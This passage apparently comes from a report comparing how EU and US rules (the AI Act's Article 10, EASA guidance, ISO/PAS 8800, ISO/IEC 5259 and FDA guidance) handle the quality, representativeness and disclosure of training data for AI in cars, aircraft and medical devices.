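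Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies directly to many AI medical devices but not to cars or aircraft. For cars and aircraft, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. Aircraft makers will therefore meet the substance of Article 10 by following aviation rules, which use EASA's own wording and methods.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

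Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing harmonised standards on dataset quality and bias. Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report, describes how existing rules and standards relate, but following it doesn't create that presumption.

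The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards defines characteristics of data quality, ways to calculate them and processes for managing them, but lets users decide what level of quality is acceptable. A separate ISO/IEC project covers functional safety and AI in any industry, and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is to provide examples of application.

### Who checks, what counts as enough, and who is told

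| | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA's guidance | FDA guidance and rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps | Safety analysis of the dataset | Comparison with the operational design domain | Comparison with the intended patients, and results by subgroup | Identify gaps that prevent compliance |
| Tracing causes | Find root causes of potential insufficiencies | Trace and reproduce each step | Investigate causes of failures | Examine the data's origin and preparation |
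| Countermeasures | Dataset requirements linked to safety requirements | More data, or a narrower domain | Corrections, some authorised in advance | Address the gaps, and prevent or reduce bias |
| Remaining risk | Assurance argument | Existing certification rules | Benefits weighed against risks | Provider judges it acceptable |

The industries differ most in who reviews the evidence. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after a problem appears, as it did with Waymo's recalls. In the EU, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, but approval does not require conformity with ISO/PAS 8800. EASA and the FDA can ask for more evidence before they approve a product. For many medical devices in the EU, the reviewer is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government.

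None of the four regimes sets a minimum number of images or a maximum share of wrong labels for every dataset. This is reasonable, because the amount of data needed depends on the safety requirement. But a company can meet a vague requirement with a weak dataset unless someone independent challenges its figures. In aviation, reviewers can work back from a set limit on catastrophic failures to the data needed, whereas a carmaker using ISO/PAS 8800 has to justify its own limit.

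Disclosure requirements also vary by industry. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a known shortage of heavy-rain data belongs in the safety analysis and the assurance argument, which the company can keep confidential. An aviation applicant shows its evidence to the authority but not to passengers. In medicine, by contrast, the FDA's draft recommends telling users about a device's known limitations, and the AI Act will require instructions that describe foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the training and test data. Such information has often been missing. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that few AI devices approved in the United States came with details of patients' race or ethnicity.
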